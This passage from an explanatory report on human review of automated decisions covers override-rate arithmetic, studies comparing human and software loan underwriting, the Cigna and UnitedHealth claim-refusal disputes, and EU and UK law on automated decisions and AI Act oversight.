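**Practice and rotation.** Mitchell and colleagues recommend training staff to recognise fatigue, moving them between duties and giving them work that preserves their skills. At a lender, staff could assess some applications each week without a score, much like Bainbridge's proposal for a period of manual control in every shift. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper is about AI agents, software that carries out tasks in many steps, and does not test these measures.

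### False alerts that keep people alert

Macnish suggested that operators who know that 60 per cent of alerts are wrong will keep checking them. He has some support from the recruiters who worked more carefully with an imperfect system and the participants who checked more after seeing the life-support aid fail. However, Bainbridge considered it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because the operator will stop trusting it. In a control room, this loss of trust would be alarm fatigue, where staff get so many false alerts that they begin to dismiss correct ones.

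The two risks arise in different circumstances. In the station example, 92 per cent of the alerts were false because pickpockets were so rare. A control room like this already has more false alerts than Macnish asked for, so alarm fatigue is the greater danger. Adding more false alerts would only take up the operator's time. A lending employee whose software is right in 98 per cent of referred cases sees few errors, and may well stop checking for them.

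Planted cases can provide surprises without making the machine worse. If the organisation removes them before anyone acts, no extra passer-by has to deal with a guard and no extra applicant gets a refusal. Fifty planted cases among 10,000 would hardly add to an employee's workload. If the organisation tells staff that it plants cases and identifies each one after the decision, they can see that the error was a test, which should also limit the loss of trust that worried Bainbridge.

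### What the override rate leaves out

Organisations often report how many of the machine's outputs their reviewers change. This override rate mixes two things that have opposite effects. For yes-or-no decisions, let *w* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *o* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes. Then:

override rate = w × c + (1 − w) × o

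error rate after review = w × (1 − c) + (1 − w) × o

Suppose that software decides 10,000 applications and gets 500 wrong. Two employees each review all of them and override 500.

| | First employee | Second employee |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected | 450 | 25 |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed | 50 | 475 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Errors after review | 100 | 950 |

The two employees override the machine at the same rate. The first removes four-fifths of the errors, while the second does no better than someone who picks 500 cases at random and nearly doubles the number of errors.

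Review reduces the number of errors only if *w* × *c* is greater than (1 − *w*) × *o*. When the software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, the employee's rate of correcting wrong outputs must be more than 19 times her rate of changing correct ones. When it is wrong in 1 per cent, the ratio must exceed 99. An employee who corrects 90 per cent of errors then adds more errors than she removes if she changes more than about 0.9 per cent of the correct outputs. As the software improves, her wrong overrides matter more, even if her skill stays the same. If the two kinds of error differ in seriousness, the organisation has to weight them as in the station example.

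The organisation can estimate *c* by planting cases with wrong outputs, but to estimate *o* it needs cases where it knows the output is right. An employee who catches 45 of 50 planted errors has an estimated rate of 90 per cent, but her true rate could plausibly be between about 78 and 97 per cent. Small tests can therefore identify only very poor reviewers. The planted cases must also resemble the machine's real mistakes. Most people would notice an applicant whose listed age is 240, but noticing it would not show that they could spot an unusual salary payment.

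These tests describe a reviewer at one moment. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) shows how to measure change over time and defines four effects. In an invented example, the lender's employees decide 80 per cent of cases correctly before they have ever had the software, 90 per cent when they first get it and 86 per cent after using it for six months. If the lender then takes it away, they decide only 74 per cent correctly.

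- The immediate effect is the gain on first getting the software, 10 points.
- The habituation effect is the change due to six months of use, −4 points.
- The global effect is the sum of these two, 6 points.
- The skilling effect compares employees who have just lost the software with those who never had it, −6 points.

Showing each employee the software's advice in a random half of her cases would not separate the benefit of the advice from the loss of skill caused by relying on it. Her skills would already have declined when she made the unassisted decisions. If seeing the advice in half her cases did as much damage as seeing it in all of them, the trial would compare 86 with 74 per cent and show a gain of 12 points, twice the true benefit of introducing the software.

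Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomly assigning each reviewer to a schedule. Some always have the software, some never do, and others start or stop using it at different dates. Comparing new users with reviewers who never had the software gives its immediate effect, and comparing long-term users with new users shows habituation. The design needs enough reviewers to fill each group, which a small control room doesn't have. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they examined dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use an algorithm.

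Their trial measures how the software affects the employees' decisions, but an organisation considering full automation also has to know whether human review improves on the software's output. It can record each output before review and later compare both the output and the final decision with the right answer. It can do this on planted cases and on a random sample that experts reassess without seeing the output or the final decision. If the final decisions contain no fewer harmful errors than the outputs, the review is not correcting the machine.

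## Credit and insurance decisions

A lender can check its loan approvals by seeing which borrowers repay. Several lenders have let researchers use repayment records to compare decisions by people, models and combinations of the two on real applications. Insurers have published much less, and most of what the public knows about their automated refusals comes from journalists and lawsuits.

### A loan application

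*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) describes the usual process for car loans in the United States. A buyer chooses a car, and the dealer sends her application electronically to several lenders. Each lender gets a credit report from one of the three national credit bureaus. If she has enough credit history, the report includes her FICO score, the most common American measure of credit risk. The lender usually adds a score of its own. Software then evaluates combinations of factors, such as the two scores, the loan amount relative to the car's value, the buyer's debts relative to her income, and the car's mileage.

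The software approves applicants with a clean history, stable finances and a sensible deal. It refuses those with bad credit records, heavy debts or very large loans for the car. It sends the rest to a credit analyst, or underwriter, because their figures fall outside the limits for automatic approval or because their data are incomplete or inconsistent, for example when a social security number does not match the address.

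The analyst does not see everything that led the software to its recommendation. She assesses the application herself under the lender's guidelines, and may phone the dealer to clarify doubtful information. She can refuse the loan, approve it, or approve it on conditions, such as a guarantor, a larger deposit or a cheaper car. Not seeing all of the software's reasoning gives her some protection against automation bias, though she knows that the application was not good enough for automatic approval.

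Lenders differ greatly in the share of loans they leave to analysts. Khoei compared them using the loan-by-loan reports that lenders must file when they sell car loans to investors. At Capital One, CarMax and Ford Credit, software underwrote almost all loans. Toyota, BMW and Ally used a mixture, Nissan's finance company still had people underwrite more than half, and Fifth Third Bank used only people. The proportions hardly changed between 2018 and 2022, despite the pandemic and the improvement in software.

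Upstart, an American online lending platform, reported that about nine in ten of the loans it arranged in 2025 needed no human involvement on its side. Like Khoei's data, this figure covers only loans that borrowers received. It doesn't show how many refused applicants had a person review their case, though human review matters more to them.

### An insurance claim

Suppose a traveller claims £180 for a broken suitcase. The insurer's software checks that her policy was in force, that it covers luggage, that the receipt matches the claim and that the claim does not resemble earlier frauds. If the claim passes every check, the software pays her within minutes. If the receipt is missing or the fraud score is high, the claim goes to a handler, who can ask for a photograph before paying all of it, part of it or nothing.

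Lemonade, an American insurer that sells through an app, has said it automatically settles about 55 per cent of claims. That figure is a share of the number of claims, not of the money paid out. An insurer could automate half of its claims by handling only small ones, such as those for suitcases, and leave large ones, such as those for house fires, to staff.

### Reasons to keep a person and reasons to remove her

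An underwriter can allow for circumstances that a credit score misrepresents. Khoei gives the example of an applicant whose finances have recovered from a bankruptcy but whose score is still low because of it. A bankruptcy stays on an American credit report for seven to ten years. The underwriter can also question an income that seems too high for the applicant's job, or tighten standards when an industry starts laying people off.

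Wrong data are a weaker argument for using an underwriter than they seem, because an underwriter can miss the same errors as the software. The software refers an application if two pieces of data conflict. But a credit bureau might have mixed up the applicant with another woman of the same name and date of birth, and the file could then show the other woman's default without any conflicting data. The software would refuse the applicant, and an underwriter with the same file probably would too. Only the applicant could recognize the mistake, so somebody has to tell her what the file contains and listen to her reply.

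Citron and Pasquale, two American law professors, argue that people should have meaningful opportunities to challenge adverse decisions based on scores that miscategorise them, and that regulators should be able to test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy. Allowing challenges does not necessarily require partial automation, since a lender can fully automate its decisions and employ people to hear appeals. Human review before a refusal mainly helps applicants who would never have appealed.

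The arguments for full automation are speed, consistency and less room for prejudice. A customer applying for credit in a showroom wants an answer before she leaves. Software gives the same application the same answer on Monday morning and Friday afternoon, and it doesn't favour applicants from the loan officer's home town. It can still reproduce prejudice in the data, so a lender has to compare its results with those of human underwriters to know whether it reduces unfairness.

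### Zarsky on efficiency and fairness

Legal scholar Tal Zarsky uses credit scoring as his main example in *The Trouble with Algorithmic Decisions* (2016). According to John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Zarsky divides objections to algorithmic decisions into those about efficiency and those about fairness, then asks whether automation and opacity strengthen these objections.

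The efficiency objections are that the data may be wrong and that human behaviour is hard to predict. For example, a model might treat a customer's request for information about her mortgage as a sign of risk when it was a sign of prudence. Zarsky considers these objections fairly weak, because accurate information from many sources can outweigh an error from one, and a bank employee's impression may be even less accurate than the score.

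The second reply is a good reason to compare systems before choosing one. The first is true on average, but a model can rank 100,000 applicants well and still be badly wrong about the woman with somebody else's default on her file. Zarsky discusses cases like hers under fairness, where the objection is that a decision can be arbitrary for one person even if the system works well overall. The summary suggests that her loss may be offset if she benefits from automated decisions most other times. That may be true of card payments, but few people apply for enough mortgages to make up for a wrong refusal.

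Other fairness objections concern who gains and who loses. A bank could use scores to find struggling customers and sell them products that favour the bank. Rich customers could pay advisers to work out how to improve their scores. The system could also disadvantage people of a particular race or sex, through its designers' biases or for reasons no one has identified. But Zarsky thinks automation could sometimes make outcomes more equal, because the prejudices of human decision-makers already help keep elites in place.

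He doubts that transparency would solve these problems. Many people already have the right to check their credit records and don't use it, and publishing the criteria may help applicants to game them. He finds the objection about autonomy hardest to answer, which is that people cannot take a meaningful part in a decision that depends on a complex automated analysis. Greater accuracy does not meet this objection. An underwriter can partly meet it by phoning the applicant, but not by just reading the file and pressing a key.

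### When discretion improved lending

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested whether lenders do better if they can adjust a model's recommendations. The 428 lenders were companies that supplied goods to other businesses on trade credit, meaning that the customer paid later. Each subscribed to a service whose neural network predicted whether a customer would pay on time and recommended a credit limit. The researchers randomly gave about half of the lenders a slider to raise or lower that limit to reflect their "expertise and private information".

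Lenders without the slider could often depart from the recommendation too, within their employers' rules, so the experiment compared more discretion with less rather than human decisions with the algorithm's.

Payment defaults fell by 13 per cent more among lenders with the slider. The improvement was concentrated among very opaque customers, meaning private firms with no public accounts or social media presence. Lenders without the slider did equally well with listed companies and private firms on social media. A supplier may know things about an obscure customer that no database contains. For example, one lender's notes recorded that a customer had promised to pay eventually, out of gratitude for generous initial terms.

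Extra discretion led to worse payment records among customers that many suppliers competed for. Some suppliers may have knowingly accepted riskier customers to win their business, since orders grew by 68 per cent more in the group with the slider. These decisions were not necessarily misjudgements of risk, but they would look like mistakes if only defaults were counted.

The slider did not increase total credit. Lenders made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and moved credit towards customers with lower scores. Discretion therefore helped some firms that the model had undervalued, while others got slightly less credit. The researchers followed the results for only two months, and Costello was on the scoring company's advisory board.

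*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports another field experiment, in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information, and only some saw the algorithm's reasons. The combined decisions were better than those of people or the algorithm alone.

In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that the algorithm was already very accurate and the gains came from correcting a small number of its mistakes. The results got worse when evaluators disagreed with it too often. Evaluators did best when they overrode it because its reasons seemed to contradict each other, for example if it treated the same job as evidence of both stability and risk. Seeing the reasons helped them choose the right cases to override, without making them disagree much more often. Together, the evaluators and the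 algorithm refused fewer good applicants and did not significantly increase approvals of people who later defaulted.

Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that evaluators at a large Asian microloan company did better, and showed less gender bias, when they had both plenty of information and the machine's explanations. These results are more encouraging than most of the research on explanations in other fields. Lenders can therefore sometimes reduce prejudice by giving their evaluators better information, without removing them from the decision.

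### When the machine did better

The best evidence for full automation comes from a large American car lender. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) describes how the lender randomly sent about two million applications either to its underwriters or to software that made the whole decision. About 140,000 of the applications became loans.

| | Loans underwritten by software, compared with those underwritten by people |
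|---|---|
| Profit | 2.7 percentage points higher (a 10.2 per cent increase) |
| Defaults | 1.6 percentage points lower (a 6.8 per cent decrease) |
| Interest rate | 0.44 percentage points higher |

Judging by the figures, almost a quarter of the loans underwritten by people ended in default, which means many of these customers were high-risk. The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and software performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. The people did much worse on riskier and more complex loans, while the software's performance stayed fairly stable.

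Part of the problem was that the underwriters were bidding against other lenders, and a low interest rate helped them win. The lender required an exception and a higher rate when a high-risk borrower wanted a loan of more than 125 per cent of the car's value. Human underwriters approved risky loans just below this limit, at lower rates than the software set. Among loans just below the limit, those underwritten by software were 8 percentage points less likely to default within three years. The lender might have reduced this gap by rewarding its underwriters differently.

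Borrowers who would have repaid in either case were better off with a human underwriter because they paid less interest. The lender's extra profit came partly from avoiding defaults and partly from charging more. The experiment showed that full automation outperformed manual operation at this lender, but it did not test partial automation, since it had no group in which an underwriter saw the software's recommendation before deciding.

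*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a small-business lender in China that has tried human, automated and combined decisions. The lender relied on loan officers until 2020, then let software decide every application, and brought officers back in mid-2023. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24 per cent, so it could no longer cover high risks by charging more, and it wanted to reach a wider range of customers. The software now analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the decision.

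Chen and colleagues compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with their estimate of what the lender would have made on the software's terms. On average, the loan officers increased profit. They increased it more when they used information that is hard to put into a database, such as whether the applicant's family would support the business or why she was involved in a lawsuit.

Loan officers added less when they came from the same town as the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and at peak hours or around national holidays. They also did worse when they asked for figures that the software had already processed, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a sign of distrust in the software. The additional information brought benefits of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of the amount lent, while the losses linked to conflicting incentives, distrust and fatigue ranged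 from about 0.2 to 1.4 per cent.

In July 2024, the company began explicitly judging its officers on the quality of their loans as well as the number. After that, personal ties and pressure to approve did less damage, but distrust of the software and fatigue did more. The study covers only loans that officers approved, so it can't show whether they refused the right applicants.

What each group knew may help explain why the results for Chinese loan officers and American car underwriters differ. The Chinese officers interviewed applicants, and the trade creditors dealt with their customers regularly. The underwriters had mostly the same records as the software and were under pressure to win deals. Discretion seems to raise accuracy when people have information that the model lacks, and to lower it when they only reinterpret the model's data.

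### When conditions change

Khoei gives another reason to keep underwriters. At some lenders, the share of decisions made by software jumps at particular credit scores, such as 720 at Nissan. Applicants just above and just below such a score are otherwise much alike, so a difference in their default rates can reveal the effect of automation. Among 179,968 Nissan and Volkswagen loans near these scores, Khoei found no significant difference before the pandemic. After the pandemic began, automated loans became 3.6 percentage points more likely than loans underwritten by people to default within a year, and 14.3 points more likely to default within three years.

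The second figure is surprisingly large, given that only 2.7 per cent of loans in the sample defaulted within three years. Khoei's method scales up a small difference in defaults because crossing the threshold changed who decided in only a small share of cases. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its size. A comparison between whole companies found a smaller effect, in which three-year defaults rose by 2.6 percentage points more at fully automated lenders than at those that also used people. The increase in one-year defaults was larger among borrowers with low incomes or low credit scores.

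After the pandemic began, people approved smaller and shorter loans than the software did. Khoei suggests they realised that government relief had temporarily inflated credit scores and that some industries were about to lay off staff. The data show that the loans changed but not why. The gap in defaults later narrowed, probably because lenders had updated their models.

Lenders that already had underwriters moved only 2.6 per cent of their loans from software to people, perhaps because they could not hire and train staff quickly enough. Fully automated lenders had no underwriters to move loans to. A lender that wants underwriters to take over in a crisis has to pay them and give them enough ordinary cases to keep up their skills, even in years when the software does equally well or better.

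### Health-claim refusals

Two American disputes concern systems in which a person was formally responsible for refusing to pay. The health insurer Cigna used a program called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") to compare the treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and flag combinations that Cigna did not consider necessary. A doctor employed by the company then signed the refusal.

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that he and his colleagues approved refusals in batches, without opening the patients' files.

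Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting technology, not AI, that it sped up payment for routine tests, and that because the reviews took place after treatment, no patient lost care. But patients could still have to pay for the treatment. Patients sued in California, arguing that their insurance plans had promised them a medical director's judgement. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed.

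The other dispute is about nH Predict, a program from a subsidiary of UnitedHealth. It estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital by comparing her with earlier patients. A lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth used these estimates to stop paying for elderly patients' care against their doctors' advice. UnitedHealth says the program only helps to plan care and does not decide what the insurance covers.

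The news site STAT reported that managers had set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the program's estimate. If so, employees had little freedom in practice to depart from the estimate, whoever formally made the decision. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract continue. Neither this ruling nor the one in the Cigna case decided whether the allegations were true, because at that stage a judge considers only whether they would support a claim if true.

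The Minnesota lawsuit alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of over 90 per cent, based on the share of appealed refusals that were overturned. It also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. On those figures, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals, of which at least 180 would succeed. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the other 99,800 refusals might include very few mistakes or tens of thousands. An insurer could estimate the number by having independent doctors reassess a random sample of the unchallenged refusals.

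### Automating approvals and reviewing refusals

One response to such cases is to let software approve applications but leave every refusal to a person. This protects people whom the software would wrongly refuse, without using staff time on applications the software would approve.

The cost depends on how well the reviewer can pick out good applicants among those the software would refuse. Suppose a lender earns £500 on each loan that is repaid and loses £4,500 on each one that is not. It breaks even on applicants with a 10 per cent risk of default, so its software rejects anyone above that. Of 10,000 applicants, it would refuse 4,000, whose average risk is 20 per cent, so 3,200 of them would have repaid. Nearly all of the refusals can therefore make commercial sense even though most of the people refused would have repaid.

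An underwriter now reviews all 4,000 cases, at £10 each, and approves 500. If 40 of these default, the lender earns £230,000 from the others, loses £180,000 on the defaults, and has £10,000 left after paying for the reviews. If 50 default, it loses £40,000 overall. The rule is affordable only if the underwriter is good at picking applicants who are likely to repay, and a lender that doubts this will want to refer only the cases nearest the cut-off.

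Even in the better result, 40 people get a loan they can't repay. The asymmetric rule rests on the assumption that approval doesn't harm the applicant, which is often false in lending. A borrower who can't afford her loan can lose her car and damage her credit record. Another borrower may repay in full by skipping meals or falling behind on rent, and the lender will record her loan as a success. Most credit models predict whether the lender will get its money back, so a loan they rate as a good risk can still harm the borrower.

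Approving a loan also involves setting its terms. The car lender's software set higher interest rates than its underwriters did, and after the pandemic began, software at other lenders approved larger and longer loans than people did. Under the asymmetric rule, nobody would have checked these decisions. A lender could limit the harm by letting software approve only loans that pass a separate affordability test, and by having staff review large or expensive loans as well as refusals.

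The rule suits insurance claims better, because a claimant who gets the full amount has no reason to complain. Wrong payments raise other customers' premiums, but only slightly. However, the insurer has to treat a partial payment as a refusal, or the software could offer £600 for a £1,000 claim and record an approval. It also has to make sure that a person examines each refused claim, rather than signing refusals in batches as doctors did in the system that ProPublica described at Cigna.

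### Applicants and passers-by

Credit applicants identify themselves to the lender and know that it is judging them. They supply much of the data, can answer questions about it and are told if they are refused. American lenders must also give them the main reasons for a refusal. A person filmed by CCTV in a station has usually supplied only her appearance and movements. If an operator watches her for ten minutes and then loses interest, she never finds out and has no decision to appeal.

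A reviewer's job is easier in lending than in a control room. A loan officer can spend half an hour interviewing an applicant, and most loans can wait a day. A CCTV operator has to interpret a silent clip while the event is still going on, and can only ask the person for an explanation by sending a guard, which is the burden the review was meant to spare them. A lender can also correct a false positive more easily, by offering the loan a week later, whereas a station can't undo a public search.

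Few applicants use their right to appeal, so it protects them less than it seems to. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only about 5 per cent of patients to appeal against a PxDx refusal. Zarsky makes the same point about people who never check their credit records. A lender or insurer that relies on appeals to find its mistakes will therefore miss most of them. But it has the applicants' names and addresses, so it can reopen a sample of refusals and contact the people it treated wrongly. A CCTV control room usually cannot do this.

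## What the law requires of human involvement

The law rules out some levels of automation and attaches duties to others. California requires a clinician to take part whenever a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. The EU's AI Act will require lenders to have people who can effectively oversee their credit-scoring systems, whether or not those people approve each decision. Other rules let the organisation choose the level of automation but give the person affected a right to an explanation or an appeal.

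### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts fully automated decisions. It applies if three conditions hold:

1. Somebody or something has made a decision about a person.
2. The decision is based solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate a person, for example by predicting her reliability or behaviour.
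3. The decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way.

The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An alert that makes a CCTV operator look at somebody for ten seconds would probably not meet the third condition, but shop software that locked a customer out might. A separate EU directive places a similar restriction on police forces when they investigate crime.

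There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

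Article 22 allows full automation in many cases. A lender that can rely on the contract exception may refuse an applicant automatically, as long as an employee will reconsider the case if the applicant objects. Low rates of appeal against insurers suggest that few people object.

A lender cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve". Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not bind courts, but an appeal court in Amsterdam took a similar approach in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had blocked for suspected fraud. It treated the decisions as solely automated because Uber had not shown that its employees played much more than a symbolic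 part in them.

### When the score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). In that case, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her, it told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

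The Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient, so the score played a determining role. Otherwise, nobody might have had to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it.

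In the four-function model, producing a credit score is part of the analysis, and the bank selects the action. After SCHUFA, producing the score can also count legally as a decision. The agency that supplies the score may therefore be making fully automated decisions even if a bank employee signs every refusal.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment as covering banks whose staff take part in decisions but almost always follow the score. This inference is reasonable, but the Court did not examine what the banks' employees did. It found the "solely automated" condition met because software had produced the score. The lender's behaviour mattered to a different condition, whether the score significantly affected the applicant. For that condition, the Court looked at how often a low score led to refusal. This rate does not show how carefully employees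 reviewed applications, because a careful employee who agrees with an accurate score may refuse as often as one who never opens a file.

A credit agency in SCHUFA's position must qualify for one of the three exceptions. The German court considered a national law on scoring but doubted that it was enough, because it regulated the use of scores and not their creation. The CJEU added that such a law must comply with the GDPR's general rules. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then went back to the German court, which had to decide whether the national exception applied.

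### What the organisation must explain

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit insufficient. But the information Dun & Bradstreet sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good. The company told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data.

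An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK needed the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges of data that led to the same value. He also wanted the company to list scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so she could check the information.

The CJEU put more weight on whether the person affected could understand the explanation. She was entitled to a concise, intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this requirement. The Austrian court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her monthly debts had been €200 lower.

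With that information, she can check whether the lender has the right figure for her debts, but not whether the model treats her worse than similar applicants. One changed figure may also reveal little about a model with thousands of variables. The Court connected the explanation to the right to contest a decision, so a lender should choose details that help her contest it. The lender cannot use the complexity of its system as a reason not to explain.

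A company cannot withhold an explanation simply by invoking trade secrecy. If it believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then balances the interests. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

The judgment concerns decisions under Article 22, so applicants cannot count on the same explanation if an employee has properly reviewed their file. Two other EU laws partly fill this gap. Under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, consumers can ask for an explanation and a human review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if a person made the decision. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al.,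 2026) points to a right to a meaningful explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act, which also covers decisions that people make with the help of high-risk systems.

### Proposals to amend Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which organisations may use fully automated decisions. Under the proposal, automation could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. This would have helped lenders, because the test in the 2018 guidelines is whether an organisation could use a less intrusive method, and a lender could nearly always employ an underwriter.

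The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, seems to have dropped the change. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposed the proposal, reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text appeared to have removed it. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists the main GDPR amendments in the negotiating position the Council agreed on 21 October 2026, and none concerns Article 22.

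The change could still return in negotiations with the European Parliament. These start only once its members have agreed their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the two institutions adopt an amendment, the current Article 22 and the Court's interpretation of it still apply.

### Effective oversight under the AI Act

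The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Article 14 requires the developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

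Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so Baum and Laux contrast it with Article 22 of the GDPR, which many lawyers read as requiring such approval. A lender whose supervisor watches for problems and steps in when necessary could satisfy Article 14 but would still need an exception under Article 22. A lender could also satisfy Article 22 by having an employee decide every case, yet fall short of Article 14 if the software gave her a score she had no means of interpreting.

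Credit scoring of individuals counts as high-risk, except in systems that detect financial fraud. Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance also count as high-risk. Software that prices car insurance or handles claims for damaged luggage is not on the list. The wording does not mention claims, so a private health insurer's software for refusing them may also fall outside the list.

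The Act covers only AI systems, which its recitals distinguish from programs that follow rules written entirely by people. If Cigna's PxDx was the simple sorting technology the company described, an insurer could probably use a similar program in Europe without triggering Article 14. Article 22 is not limited to AI, because a program that applies a simple rule is still doing automated processing.

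Adding a human reviewer also does not take a system out of the high-risk category if the reviewer cannot in practice overturn its output, according to draft Commission guidelines cited by Bauer (2026) in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that Article 14 requires human overseers to be capable of the task, which regulators cannot easily verify. A regulator can see that a lender has appointed and trained someone, but not whether that person would notice a mistake. He cites the automation bias in the knee study, although the clinicians in that study did much better with the software than without it.

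These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit and insurance, they now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

### Two people for each face

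Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people from a distance, usually by comparing their faces with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. The rule applies when a camera system identifies a wanted man, but not when it detects an abandoned bag without identifying the owner.

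How much the second person adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 10 per cent of the software's false matches. If their errors are independent, both confirm only 1 per cent. If the same lookalikes always fool both of them, they still confirm 10 per cent. Separate verification at least stops the second person from copying the first. But requiring both to confirm a match also means losing more correct ones. If each independently rejects 10 per cent of correct matches, the police lose 19 per cent of them.

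The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Governments are most likely to want such systems in these fields, so the protection may depend on national legislation. Under the recitals, one of the two people can be the system's operator, and it may be enough for the system to log both checks automatically. Such a log would show that two people confirmed the match, but not whether either of them compared the faces.

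Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in certain serious crimes. Even for these purposes, police may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. Such a decision therefore requires at least one person's judgement, even where national law has removed the requirement for two people.

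### Britain

Britain kept a version of Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with looser rules that took effect in February 2026. British organisations can now make most significant decisions automatically if they have an ordinary legal basis for using the data and provide safeguards. They must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data still face restrictions closer to the old ones.

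The new rules define a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can also make regulations specifying that certain kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful.

The Information Commissioner's Office regulated data protection before the Act. Under its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* from that period, reviewers should take an active part, weigh up the system's recommendation, consider the available data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to disagree. An employee who sees only a score and has no time to open the file would not meet this description. The guidance is more specific than the Act, but courts do not have to follow it.

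Meaningful human involvement matters less for an ordinary British loan than it would under the GDPR. If the lender's reviewer has only a token role, the lender may still use the system but must give applicants the safeguards. Meaningful involvement matters more for a shop that uses facial recognition to exclude suspected thieves, because biometric data used to identify people count as sensitive.

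British police have used live facial recognition without a statute written for it, relying on common-law powers and general laws about human rights, data protection and equality. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had also done too little to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

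The force pointed out that an officer checked each match before anyone acted. The judges accepted that this was an important safeguard but did not accept that it fulfilled the force's duty under equality law, because people also make mistakes, especially when identifying others. An organisation may therefore have to test its software even if a person makes every final decision. In December 2025, the Home Office opened a consultation on a specific legal framework for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies.

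### The United States

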